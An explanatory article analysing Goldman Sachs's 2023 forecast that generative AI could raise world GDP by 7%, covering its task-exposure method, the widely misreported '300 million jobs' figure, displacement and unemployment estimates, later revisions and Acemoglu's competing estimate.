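# Goldman Sachs's 2023 forecast that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7%

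## What Goldman Sachs forecast and the work tasks it counted

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content; the models behind ChatGPT are the best-known example. On 26 March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT came out, the investment bank Goldman Sachs sent its clients a report on how the technology might affect the economy, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues. The bank reserved the report for clients, so most people learned its figures from the press or from the bank's public summary, *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*.

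Hatzius and colleagues estimated that generative AI could raise US labor productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, and could eventually raise annual world GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion. The US gain would come "following widespread adoption", with the ten years starting when about half of businesses use the technology. The world gain depends on whether AI "delivers on its promise". The economists were so uncertain about AI's capability and timing that they left the result out of the bank's baseline growth forecasts. They presented the 7% as a potential gain and did not tie it to a calendar year.

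Labor productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. It rises when people work with better methods, and also when they simply have more equipment. To exclude the effect of additional equipment, economists use total factor productivity (TFP), which compares output with labor and capital combined. If a firm doubles its output per worker only by buying more machines, its labor productivity doubles but its TFP may hardly change. Some well-known rival forecasts are for TFP, so they cannot be compared directly with Goldman's figure for labor productivity. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two of these forecasts from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, which use the same formula but reach very different conclusions.

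Goldman's economists estimated that generative AI could raise annual US productivity growth by roughly 1.5 percentage points, doubling it from about 1.5% to 3.0%. The 1.5% starting point was their figure for the recent pace of growth, while Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth* (2023) gave an average of 1.3% for the decade through 2022.

GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The 7% is how much higher world GDP would be in total than without AI, not how much it would grow each year. If the world economy would otherwise grow 3% a year, after ten years it would be 34% larger than at the start, or 44% larger with the AI gain. Growth of 7% a year would almost double it over the same period.

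### The task count

The forecast depends on an estimate of how much current work generative AI could do. To make this estimate, Hatzius and colleagues used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks in more than 900 occupations. They first reviewed the literature on likely uses of generative AI and judged 13 of 39 work activities "exposed", meaning that AI could do tasks of that type. The 13 are mostly information work: finding and processing information, analyzing data, checking compliance with standards, scheduling, keeping records, and administration. They do not include writing new software, and the closest activity is explaining or translating existing code.

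Each activity can be easy or hard, and O*NET grades it on a seven-point scale. The economists assumed that AI could manage tasks up to level 4. For the activity "performing administrative activities", their appendix gives these examples:

- Level 2: completing routine paperwork.
- Level 4: completing tax forms for a small business.
- Level 6: serving as the benefits director of a large computer sales firm.

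AI could do the first two under the baseline assumption and could not do the third.

They then estimated the share of each occupation's workload that AI could replace by averaging over its essential tasks, weighted by importance and complexity. Suppose an office job consists of scheduling at level 3, with a weight of 4; data analysis at level 5, with a weight of 3; and receiving visitors, also with a weight of 3. The analysis is too hard and receiving visitors is not one of the thirteen activities, so only the scheduling counts, and the exposed share is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The weights do not measure how much time people spend on each task. They assigned zero exposure to occupations in which people spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical labor, even if those jobs also involve paperwork.

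Goldman Sachs's economists estimated that about two-thirds of US occupations were exposed to some degree of automation by AI, and that in most of those AI could take over between 25% and 50% of the workload. Their central result, which weighted each occupation by the number of people in it, was that AI could automate a quarter of current US work tasks. The share was 46% in office and administrative support, 44% in legal work, 6% in construction and 4% in installation, maintenance and repair. They used a similar method for the euro area and estimated 24%. For the rest of the world, they adjusted for each country's mix of industries and assumed no effect on farming in emerging economies, which brought the worldwide estimate to 18% of work.

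The economists reran the US count under other assumptions. Lowering the difficulty limit to level 2 cuts the exposed share from 25% to 14%. Raising it to level 6 increases the share only to 27%, although it nearly doubles their productivity estimate. The share rises much further, to 35%, only in a scenario where AI works with robots to automate physical tasks. So the ceiling on the count comes mainly from the choice of thirteen activities and the exclusion of physical jobs, and very little from the difficulty limit.

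In *Noahpinion's Nobody knows how many jobs will "be automated" (2023)*, the economist Noah Smith objected to counts of this kind because a government list of tasks does not fully describe a job. Few such lists include "massaging the ego of your boss", which Smith suspected is a significant part of many jobs and harder to automate than filling in spreadsheets. He was criticizing an older study by Frey and Osborne, who had labeled whole occupations as automatable or not. Smith had not seen Goldman's method, and he gave the bank credit for counting tasks rather than jobs, as earlier researchers had. But his objection also applies to Goldman's estimate, since the bank's economists used the same database and also relied on their own judgment of what a machine could do. If the missing tasks mostly involve dealing with people in this way, Goldman's estimate of a quarter is too high.

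### What "300 million jobs" means

The most widely repeated figure appears in the report's opening summary. Extrapolating to the world, the economists wrote that generative AI "could expose the equivalent of 300mn full-time jobs to automation." *Equivalent* means that the figure adds up parts of jobs. If AI can do a quarter of the work of each of four people, that counts as one exposed full-time job, and all four people may still have jobs. The figure also does not quite fit with the 18%. Together they imply a base of about 1.7 billion full-time jobs, far below a world workforce of more than three billion, and the report's text does not explain the difference.

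Three days after Goldman published its forecast, SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, reported in *300 Million Jobs on AI Chopping Block?* (2023) that Goldman's economists predicted 300 million jobs "could be eliminated". A Forbes headline said Goldman predicted that 300 million jobs "Will Be Lost Or Degraded". Omaar objected in *Claims About Generative AI Replacing Jobs Are Hyperbolic and Misleading* that Forbes had presented a measure of exposure as nearly certain displacement. According to Noahpinion, the newsletter Inside.com reported that 25% of jobs were "at risk of replacement". Bloomberg and CNN reported the forecast correctly. But the error was still appearing in October 2025, when the financial site 24/7 Wall St. ran Austin Smith's *Goldman Sachs Is Saying 300m Jobs Will Be Lost to AI* (2025).

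Goldman's estimate of displaced workers, people whose jobs AI takes over and who must find others, is much smaller. In 2023 the economists assumed for illustration that AI would replace a job outright if at least half of its weighted tasks were exposed. Such jobs made up 7% of US employment (the match with the 7% for world GDP is a coincidence). Briggs has since raised the estimate. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, it was 6% to 7% of US workers in August 2025 and up to 9% in October 2026, with slower hiring reducing employment by a further 3%.

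### The count against the AI of late 2026

Hatzius and colleagues set the difficulty limit the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and they had no test of AI on O*NET tasks to support it. Level 4 is now out of date as a description of what AI can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a model released in September 2026, shows the model filling in a Form 1040, the US individual income tax return, and describes it updating customer records and organizing a calendar. These tasks closely resemble the 2023 examples for level 4. The same model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Some of the appendix's examples for level 6, such as studying international tax laws or explaining a complex physics experiment to a general audience, are ordinary requests to a chatbot.

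Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (March 2026) still gives 300 million exposed jobs worldwide and 25% for the United States, now worded as a share of work hours. The unchanged count is less surprising given that raising the difficulty limit adds little under the 2023 method. The list of thirteen activities is probably more out of date than the limit. The 2023 forecast put computer and mathematical occupations at only 29% exposed, below sales and below community and social services. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) then placed computer programmers among the workers at highest risk of displacement.

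Excluding physical work has held up better so far. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, reports a sharp gain on five benchmarks. In August 2026 the best system succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on a quarter of the tasks, and by November it did so on 43% of them. That share had risen by only eight percentage points in the year before August. Most real-robot tasks remain unsolved and the robots are slow, so excluding physical jobs is still reasonable when counting what AI can do today, but it is a much weaker assumption for a forecast that covers a decade or more.

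A model may be able to do a task but not do it reliably. The best direct test of this, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), uses the same database, O*NET. It selected 6,648 tasks that involve text and on which a language model could plausibly save time, and had 41 models answer realistic examples of them. Workers with experience in the relevant job rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept it without edits. Across all models, 60% of answers reached that standard, 49.7% matched an average worker and 27% were better than one. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Today's models are a year newer and surely do better.

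They found that success fell only slowly as tasks got longer, by about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the time a person would need. The models failed at many short tasks but completed many long ones. Length is not the same as O*NET's difficulty level, but this pattern is hard to reconcile with Goldman's clean cut-off, below which AI can do everything and above which it can do nothing. Legal work ranked second for exposure in Goldman's count and had the lowest success rate of any field in the test, 49.8%. These results are compatible, because lawyers do a lot of work of the exposed kind and much of it is hard for AI to do acceptably. But a count that treats every exposed task as fully automatable will overstate the savings in such a field.

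Whole assignments are even harder for AI than single tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as design, data analysis and video work. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. The agents completed fewer than 3% of the projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the best result by July 2026 was 16.1%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That is more than a sixfold rise in about eight months.

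The research institute Epoch AI ran a similar trial on newer models, giving them its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) added the strongest public models, and none of the six systems tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one small research organization, so its results may not represent the US economy, but its tasks, unlike those in most benchmarks, require the model to find the context for itself, as an employee would.

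Even reliable automation has to be worth its cost. When Briggs and a colleague, Sarah Dong, revisited the question in 2025, they considered how repetitive an occupation's tasks are, how much damage an error would do, how closely the tasks depend on one another, and what the exposed tasks are worth compared with wages. The 2023 count includes none of these factors. According to Goldman Sachs, they also estimated that 2.5% of US employment would be at risk if the uses of AI current at the time spread across the whole economy and employers cut staff in proportion to the efficiency gained. That is a tenth of the share of work that the bank calls exposed.

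## How automated tasks and re-employed workers raise US productivity

The task count measures what AI could do. To forecast output from it, Hatzius and colleagues also had to make assumptions about what would happen to the people who now do those tasks. They assumed that AI would replace the 7% of jobs in which at least half of tasks are exposed. They assumed that workers in the 63% of jobs with 10% to 49% of tasks exposed would stay and get more done with AI's help. They expected little effect on the remaining 30%.

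Their estimate of 1.5 percentage points a year adds up three effects on output per worker:

- Partly exposed workers produce more, because they use some of the time that AI frees for other productive work.
- Employers get the work of the replaced jobs done with less labor.
- Most displaced workers find new jobs that are "only slightly less productive" than their old ones, which changes the average.

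The economists did not publish a formula or the size of each effect, so the breakdowns below are reconstructed from the figures they did publish.

### Partly exposed workers

For the 63%, the economists relied on five academic studies of firms that had adopted AI. The studies estimated how much adoption added to a firm's annual growth in output per worker:

| Study | Added growth (percentage points a year) |
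|---|---|
| Alderucci and coauthors (2022) | 6.8 |
| Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2022) | 2.7 |
| Behrens and Trunschke (2020) | 2.6 |
| Acemoglu and coauthors (2022) | 1.9 |
| Bessen and Righi (2019) | 1.7 |

The median is 2.6 points. All five concern AI from before ChatGPT, and Hatzius and colleagues acknowledged that this makes the results hard to extrapolate. Firms that adopt a technology early also tend to be well run, so some of their faster growth may have other causes. A gain in the years just after adoption may not continue for a decade.

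The economists can't have applied the median directly. If 63% of workers each gained 2.6 points a year, that alone would add 1.6 points to national productivity growth, more than the whole estimate. Their scenario without displacement gives a better idea of what they used. Productivity growth in that scenario rises by 1.2 points in the text and 1.3 in the chart. That works out to 1.7 to 1.9 points for each of the 70% of workers with meaningful exposure, close to the two lowest studies. After ten years, each of these workers would produce about a fifth more. To do so, they would have to turn roughly 40% to 80% of the time AI frees into extra output, since it would take over between a quarter and a half of the workload in most exposed jobs.

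In the same scenario, with no displacement, at least four-fifths of the gain remains, so the forecast depends much more on this group than on lost jobs.

Academic studies that Goldman has since compiled provide better evidence on generative AI and show an average productivity gain of 23%, according to Fortune (2026). Spread over ten years, that is 2.1 points a year, slightly more than seems necessary for the 2023 estimate. But the effect on national productivity depends heavily on whether the 23% applies to a whole job or only to the tasks for which people use AI. If those tasks are a third of the job, the worker's total output rises by only about 7%, and the 63% of workers together add about 0.4 points a year to national productivity growth instead of more than 1.

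The effect on jobs and wages also depends on which tasks AI takes over. On a Goldman Sachs podcast recorded in June 2026, the MIT researcher Neil Thompson compared taxi drivers with proofreaders. Satellite navigation automated the most expert part of driving a taxi, knowing the routes. Many more people could then do the job, and wages fell. Spell-checkers automated the least expert part of proofreading, and the number of proofreaders fell while their pay rose. Goldman's 50% cut-off treats both cases alike, because it depends only on the share of weighted work exposed to AI.

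### Workers whose jobs AI replaces

Suppose 100 workers make 100 units of output, and AI takes over the jobs of 7 of them. The other 93, with the AI, still make 100 units, so output per worker rises by 7.5% while GDP stays the same. If the 7 then find jobs at 90% of their old productivity, they add 6.3 units. GDP and output per worker are now both 6.3% higher than at the start, since all 100 people are working again. Re-employment therefore accounts for the entire gain in GDP, though it reduces the gain in productivity slightly, from 7.5% to 6.3%.

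The example gives a larger gain than Goldman's calculation. A gain of 6.3% over ten years is about 0.6 percentage points a year, but subtracting the contribution of partly exposed workers from Goldman's published figures leaves only 0.3 to 0.4 points for displaced workers. Goldman may have assumed that AI saves less than the full labor of a job that is only just over half exposed, or that some displaced workers never return to work.

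### Stronger AI, weaker AI and more displacement

Hatzius and colleagues recalculated their estimate with different assumptions about AI's capability and the number of jobs it replaces. They used the same ten-year period in every scenario.

| Scenario | Added US productivity growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| Much weaker AI (difficulty level 2) | 0.3 |
| Slightly weaker AI | 0.8 |
| No displacement | 1.2 (text) or 1.3 (chart) |
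| Baseline (difficulty level 4) | 1.5 |
| Slightly stronger AI | 2.4 |
| More displacement | 2.4 |
| Much stronger AI (difficulty level 6) | 2.9 |

Slightly stronger AI raises the exposed share of work only from 25% to 26%, yet it raises the productivity gain from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points, and the economists did not explain why. A likely cause is the 50% cut-off. If many occupations are just under half exposed, a small increase moves all of their workers from the assisted group to the replaced group. That would also explain why the scenario with more displacement gives the same 2.4-point gain. If so, the upper half of the range depends heavily on a cut-off the economists chose for illustration.

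Today's models have passed level 4, so judged on capability alone, the higher scenarios are now more accurate than the baseline. But every scenario also assumes that AI is reliable and that employers reorganize work around it.

### Whether displaced workers find new work

Hatzius and colleagues supported their assumption that displaced workers find jobs by citing a 2022 study by the economist David Autor and coauthors. Autor's team used census data to show that 60% of US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Goldman's economists inferred that new occupations created by technology account for more than 85% of job growth since then. This is strong evidence that the economy as a whole has not run out of work, but weaker evidence that the people who lose their jobs find new ones, since over eighty years most of the jobs in new occupations will have gone to younger generations.

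The next chart in the 2023 forecast, from a 2019 study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, gives reason to doubt that new work will offset displacement. The study separated the labor demand that technology destroys from the demand it creates through new tasks. The two roughly balanced for the first half of the postwar period, but displacement has outpaced new work since the 1980s. Hatzius and colleagues accepted that generative AI could reduce labor demand in the near term if it follows the pattern of earlier information technology, but they kept re-employment in their baseline.

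Acemoglu raised this objection in Nathan and Grimberg's *Gen AI* (2024), a Goldman report that printed both sides of the argument. Asked about Autor's finding, he agreed that technology had transformed work but said that this was "not a law of nature". He thought the outcome depends on which technologies people invent and how they use them. He hoped AI would create new tasks but saw no guarantee that it would. His forecast therefore leaves out any gain from new tasks or from workers moving to other jobs.

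Briggs replied in the same issue that growth has historically come mainly from technology moving resources to new uses. He expected AI to raise demand for work in which people keep an advantage, and to allow things that were previously too expensive or technically impossible. He also pointed to information technology, which directly created jobs for web designers and digital marketers and, by raising incomes, increased demand for workers in health care, education and restaurants. Goldman estimates that this disagreement accounts for 2.4 points of the gap of almost 9 points between the two forecasts of total factor productivity. Most of the rest comes from differing estimates of how many tasks will be worth automating.

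Both men repeated their positions in more detail on the June 2026 podcast. Briggs said that the US economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million, so creating jobs 5% faster would be enough to absorb everyone AI displaces. His arithmetic is right, since 5% of 30 million is 1.5 million a year, or 15 million over ten years, which is the number of workers he expects AI to displace. The increase is small compared with total job creation, but it is larger than the economy's net job growth, which is about 1 million a year in his figures.

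Acemoglu answered that job creation has kept pace with destruction in some periods and not in others. Since about 1980 the economy has created fewer jobs for people without a college degree, and their wages and the share of such men in work have suffered. If the same happened in office work, it would produce roughly the limited losses he expects, a net decline of less than 2% to 4% within five years. His reading of the history is the more careful one. Autor's figures show that new work eventually appears, but the record since 1980 shows that it can take decades to reach the groups that lost out.

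Pay is an imperfect measure of productivity, but it offers a rough check on the claim that the new jobs are only slightly less productive. Goldman later followed more than 20,000 Americans over four decades. According to the CHRO Association, a body for senior human-resources executives, workers displaced by technology took a pay cut over 3% larger than other displaced workers did when they found new jobs, and their earnings then grew more slowly for a decade.

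The first workers to lose AI-exposed jobs are following a similar path. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that those displaced since 2025 took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The delays were longer for workers aged 35 and over.

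These losses are serious for the workers, but they have less effect on the forecast. If the 7 workers in the example returned at 70% of their old productivity instead of 90%, GDP would still rise by 4.9%. Most of that part of the gain would disappear only if many of them never worked again.

### How much unemployment Goldman expects

Goldman's later forecasts assume that productivity will rise 15% once businesses have fully adopted AI. In 2025 Briggs and Dong estimated from past episodes that each 1% gain in productivity from technology raises the unemployment rate by 0.3 percentage points, and that the effect disappears after two years. Goldman Sachs said this implies a temporary rise in unemployment of about half a percentage point if the productivity gain arrives gradually. Briggs and Dong also estimated that AI would displace 6% to 7% of workers, with a range of 3% to 14%.

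The bank's economists expected the rise in the unemployment rate to peak at about 0.6 percentage points in early 2026, or roughly one million more unemployed people. In their less favorable cases, given in the newsletter article *Don't expect an AI job apocalypse*, the rate rises by 1.2 points if businesses adopt AI faster or if AI displaces more labor than past technologies did. If both happen, it rises by 2.4 points, or about four million people. Even then, they expected the increase to be temporary.

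Briggs's estimate of the share of workers displaced rose to 9% because the method changed. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* explains that the earlier figure was based on the number of unemployed people, while the new one counts the flow of workers out of their jobs. Someone who loses a job and soon finds another barely affects the unemployment rate but still counts as displaced. Each 1% of productivity growth from technology destroys 0.5% to 0.6% of jobs over two years, so 15% growth would displace 9% of workers at the upper rate. The higher figure doesn't mean that Goldman expects more lasting unemployment. Briggs still expects the unemployment rate to rise by less than one percentage point at its peak, provided that the losses are spread over ten years and most people find work within one.

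That proviso may not hold. In October 2026 Briggs found that companies have automated routine jobs mostly during recessions. In the 25 occupations he judged hardest hit by technology, from photo processors to bank tellers, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point rise in national unemployment, Lichtenberg reports. A recession would therefore concentrate job losses in the years when new jobs are hardest to find, making the baseline's smooth ten-year path too optimistic.

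### The jobs data of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Briggs and Dong found no significant link between AI exposure and job growth, unemployment, layoffs, hours or pay. In December the bank still reported no economy-wide effect, but Fortune (2025) noted that companies discussing AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply than others.

Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) describes an analysis by the economist Elsie Peng, who found an effect on employment once jobs in which AI substitutes for people were separated from jobs in which it assists them. She estimated that AI had reduced US job growth by a net 16,000 a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. AI added about 9,000 jobs a month in the assisted group, which offset part of the loss. This gives some support to the 2023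 forecast's distinction between replaced and assisted workers. Peng thought the true net effect was probably smaller, because her figures don't fully count hiring for data centers or the extra demand that higher productivity creates.

At the start of the year, Goldman's economists predicted that employment in exposed industries would fall by at least 20,000 a month in 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. By June the bank put the net loss in those industries at about 11,000 a month. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the job cuts employers blamed on AI fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October. Goldman counts 208,000 such cuts since May 2023, a tiny number beside the 29 million jobs destroyed in the US every year. The count understates AI's effect because it leaves out hiring freezes and posts that companies leave unfilled,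 but it may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway.

The clearest sign of a wider effect came in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, reports that Jan Hatzius, the bank's chief economist, found statistically significant links between AI adoption and both weaker employment growth and higher unemployment. He compared US industries outside manufacturing by the share of firms using AI. Briggs's note four days earlier had found a significant link only with unemployment. The link with employment growth was slightly negative but not significant, according to 赵, in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*. The employment growth result is not yet firm because its significance changed within a week, although Goldman's December update again described it as significant.

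Even a firm correlation would not show that AI was the cause. Technology companies use AI more than most, but they also hired too many people during the pandemic, as Briggs and Dong acknowledged in 2025.

Independent researchers are similarly divided. In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used payroll records to show that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed ones. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, a paper by another group of economists, found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. After the release, graduates with AI-related skills found jobs faster and earned more. The earlier start doesn't rule out a later effect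 of AI, but it is a good reason not to attribute the whole 19% to the technology.

The Stanford team also found that the adjustment came mainly through employers hiring fewer young people. With past technologies, employment in 17 of Briggs's 25 occupations shrank mostly because more workers left or lost their jobs. Goldman based its displacement estimates on that older pattern, so they are a poor guide to what happens to people employers never hire.

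## How the US estimate becomes 7% of world GDP

Hatzius and colleagues extended the US estimate to other countries by adjusting for each country's mix of industries and leaving out farming in emerging economies, as they had in the worldwide task count, instead of repeating the full US calculation for each one. The estimated gain is therefore almost as large as the US gain in countries with many office workers, and smaller in countries with many builders. The average across the countries the bank covers was 1.4 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year for ten years, compared with 1.5 for the United States.

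The 1.4-point average is high because Goldman Sachs weighted countries by the size of their economies at market exchange rates. This gives most of the weight to rich countries, where more work is exposed to AI. The estimate that AI could automate 18% of the world's work instead weights countries by their number of workers, so India counts for more than the United States.

Countries differ in their access to AI as well as in their industry mix. According to the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), only one in four people in low-income countries used the internet in 2022, and emerging and developing economies had less than a quarter of the world's data center capacity in mid-2025. AI systems trained mostly on English-language data may also need costly adaptation there. Goldman's economists expected the gains to reach emerging economies later but did not reduce them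 for these reasons. Such a reduction would have a limited effect on the world total. Emerging economies produce roughly 40% of world GDP at market exchange rates, so halving their gains would lower the total gain by about 15%.

### The gap between 7% and 15%

An extra 1.4 points a year for ten years compounds to almost 15% (1.014^10 ≈ 1.149). A 7% gain over the same period needs less than 0.7 points a year. Yet Hatzius and colleagues went from 1.4 points to 7% in a single sentence, without showing a calculation.

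Goldman gave a partial explanation within a few months. Kamel (2023), in *Generative AI set to boost global labour productivity in next decade*, reports that the bank regarded 7% as the direct effect. The gain would be closer to 13% if very few workers lost their jobs permanently and the capital stock (the equipment, software and buildings that businesses use) grew in line with labor productivity. Growth in capital per worker is called capital deepening.

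Workers who can do more usually need more capital. If AI lets an airline's planners and booking staff handle 15% more flights, the airline still can't carry 15% more passengers until it buys more planes. In the standard model of economic growth, the gain without new capital depends on labor's share of national income. With the 62% share Goldman later used for the United States, making every worker 15% more effective raises GDP by only about 9% if the capital stock stays the same. That gain would fall to 7% if about 3% of workers never returned to work.

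This is a reconstruction, and Goldman may have reached 7% in another way. Permanent job losses alone probably do not explain the 7%. About 7% of workers would have to leave work for good to reduce a 15% gain to that level, but Goldman assumed in its 2023 forecast that most displaced workers would find new jobs. The 13% is slightly below 15%, perhaps because the bank allowed for a few permanent losses or counted no gain in countries it does not cover.

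If this reading is right, 7% is the gain in an economy where businesses barely invest in response to AI. But Goldman expected more investment than that. Kamel reports that in July 2023 its economists thought AI-related investment could reach 4% of US GDP within ten years. So if the 1.4 points is correct, the long-run gain should be nearer 13% to 15%, and the 7% headline understates the bank's own forecast.

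Confusing labor productivity with total factor productivity (TFP) can also lead to an overestimate. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization of central banks, drew on Goldman's forecast and a similar one when they assumed an extra 1.5 percentage points of TFP growth a year. Their model then added the investment that follows. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), lists their result as GDP almost 30% higher after ten years. Goldman's 1.5 points is for labor productivity, which already includes the effect of any added capital, so the BIS figure probably counts part of the gain twice.

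### Goldman's later figures

The bank has since published several other figures. They differ in region, in date and in what they assume about capital.

| Published | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 7% | Direct gain in world GDP after widespread adoption |
| By July 2023 | 13% | The same gain if capital grows and few workers lose their jobs for good |
| October 2023 | 10–15% | Long-run gain in world GDP if capital grows and no worker is permanently displaced |
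| October 2023 | 0.4 points | Addition to US GDP growth in the year 2034 |
| June 2024 | 15% | Gain in US labor productivity and GDP after full adoption, if capital grows |
| June 2024 | 9.2% | The TFP part of that 15% |
| June 2024 | 6.1% | US GDP in 2034 compared with an economy without AI |

In October 2023 Goldman included AI in its official growth forecasts for the first time. According to Anstey, writing for Bloomberg, Goldman forecast that AI would add 0.1 percentage points to US growth in 2027, rising to 0.4 points in 2034, when the economy would grow 2.3%. It forecast additions of 0.3 points in the euro area and 0.2 in China by 2034, and 0.3 in Japan by 2033. These additions are small compared with the 1.5 points that the same economists thought AI could add to US productivity growth.

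Slow adoption is one cause of the lower figure, but Goldman Sachs also gave two reasons why the net gain would be smaller than 15% even in the long run. The first is overlap with existing technology. Computers, software and communications equipment have been the main driver of productivity growth in major economies for 20 to 30 years, and the bank's forecasts already assumed that such progress would continue. AI will provide some of that progress, and some of the money spent on it would otherwise have gone to other technology. Adding the whole AI gain to the old forecast would count this growth twice.

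The second reason is that underlying productivity growth is slowing. In *Generative AI's economic contribution likely to rise, Goldman Sachs says*, Cabral quotes the bank's economists on research suggesting that TFP grows by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage. An economy that adds 2 units of output a year to a starting level of 100 grows 2%. When it reaches 150, adding 2 units is growth of only 1.3%. Part of AI's contribution would therefore offset a slowdown that would have happened anyway.

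Only a rare break in the pattern would change this. Goldman's economists counted three such breaks since the 1500s and did not think AI was comparable to the industrial revolution or the adoption of electricity. Seven months earlier, they had compared AI's productivity gain in size to the electric motor's. The two statements are compatible if AI brings one decade of strong productivity growth without permanently changing the pace of progress. But Briggs and Kodnani called predictions of superintelligence "very premature" partly because of the limits of the models they knew in 2023, and many of those limits no longer apply.

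The two offsets also explain how an addition of 0.4 points becomes a gain of 6.1%. If the addition rises evenly from 0.1 points in 2027 to 0.4 in 2034, US GDP ends up about 2% above the old forecast. In Nathan and Grimberg, Briggs removed the offsets, compared the forecast with an economy without AI, and got a gain of 6.1%. By this arithmetic, about two-thirds of AI's contribution replaces growth the bank had already expected.

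Two years later the forecast had hardly changed. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy’s Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) puts US productivity growth at 1.7% a year through 2029 and 1.9% in the early 2030s. Potential GDP growth, the pace the economy can sustain, rises from 2.1% to the 2.3% the bank had forecast for 2034. Both productivity figures are far below the 3% the 2023 estimate implied.

Briggs kept the 15% baseline on the Goldman Sachs podcast in June 2026. Lichtenberg reports that in October the bank judged AI's boost to the US economy to be nearing its peak. That boost probably comes from the current surge in AI investment, since most of the forecast productivity gain is still to come.

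### Acemoglu's estimate of less than 1%

The best-known challenge to Goldman's figures is Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which uses Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, if a technology cuts costs in one part of the economy, TFP rises by approximately that part's share of GDP multiplied by the percentage cost saving. For example, a technology that saves 10% of the cost of activities worth 5% of GDP raises TFP by about 0.5%.

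His calculation has five steps:

1. AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, measured by their value.
2. Within ten years, automation will be worth its cost for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI saves 27% of the labor cost of those tasks. Multiplying 4.6% by 27% gives 1.24%.
4. Labor is only part of the cost of production. His result of 0.66% for TFP implies a labor share of about 53%.
5. Some tasks are harder for AI to learn than those in the early studies. Allowing for them reduces the gain to 0.53%.

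Businesses will also invest more, so he expected GDP to rise by about 0.9% over the ten years. An earlier version of his paper put the upper limit for the TFP gain at 0.71%, and some comparisons still use that figure.

Acemoglu told Nathan and Grimberg that the 27% is the average of two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support. He left out a third experiment, in which programmers with an AI assistant saved 56%, because he thought the task was too simple to represent other work. The 23%, he said, comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, by Neil Thompson's group at MIT. The calculation included no comparable estimate for language models.

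### Briggs's explanation of the difference

Briggs responded by changing Acemoglu's assumptions until the estimate matched Goldman's. His chart divides the difference as follows:

| Change in assumption | TFP gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 0.5 |
| Slightly more tasks exposed to AI | +0.3 |
| AI automates all exposed tasks, including those not worth automating today | +4.3 |
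| Larger cost savings on each task | +0.9 |
| More output from workers who keep their jobs | +0.8 |
| Displaced workers move to new jobs, and AI creates new tasks | +2.4 |
| Goldman's estimate | 9.2 |

Capital deepening then adds about 6 points, which brings the gain in GDP to 15%.

The largest item, 4.3 points for tasks not worth automating today, is larger than the effect of changing that assumption alone. Removing only the 23% limit from Acemoglu's calculation raises his TFP gain from 0.53% to 2.3%, an increase of 1.8 points. The assumptions multiply one another, so each change adds more after the others have been made. Briggs acknowledged that the size of each item depends on the order of the changes, and he averaged two orders to reduce the problem.

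The comparison also mixes two time periods. Acemoglu's 0.53% is for the next ten years, while Goldman's 9.2% assumes that businesses have fully adopted AI. Briggs wrote that many exposed tasks are not cost-effective to automate now and may not become so within ten years. It is fairer to compare the two GDP figures for 2034. Goldman's 6.1% is almost seven times Acemoglu's 0.9%, while its TFP figure is seventeen times his.

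Briggs expected the limit to disappear because the cost of new technology tends to fall quickly. Once a company has built an AI application, running it for one more task costs very little. He estimated that fully automating exposed tasks would save several thousand dollars per worker per year. Acemoglu agreed that technology improves and gets cheaper, but he doubted that more data and computing power would improve AI as quickly as the industry expected. He also thought the design of language models might limit what they could do.

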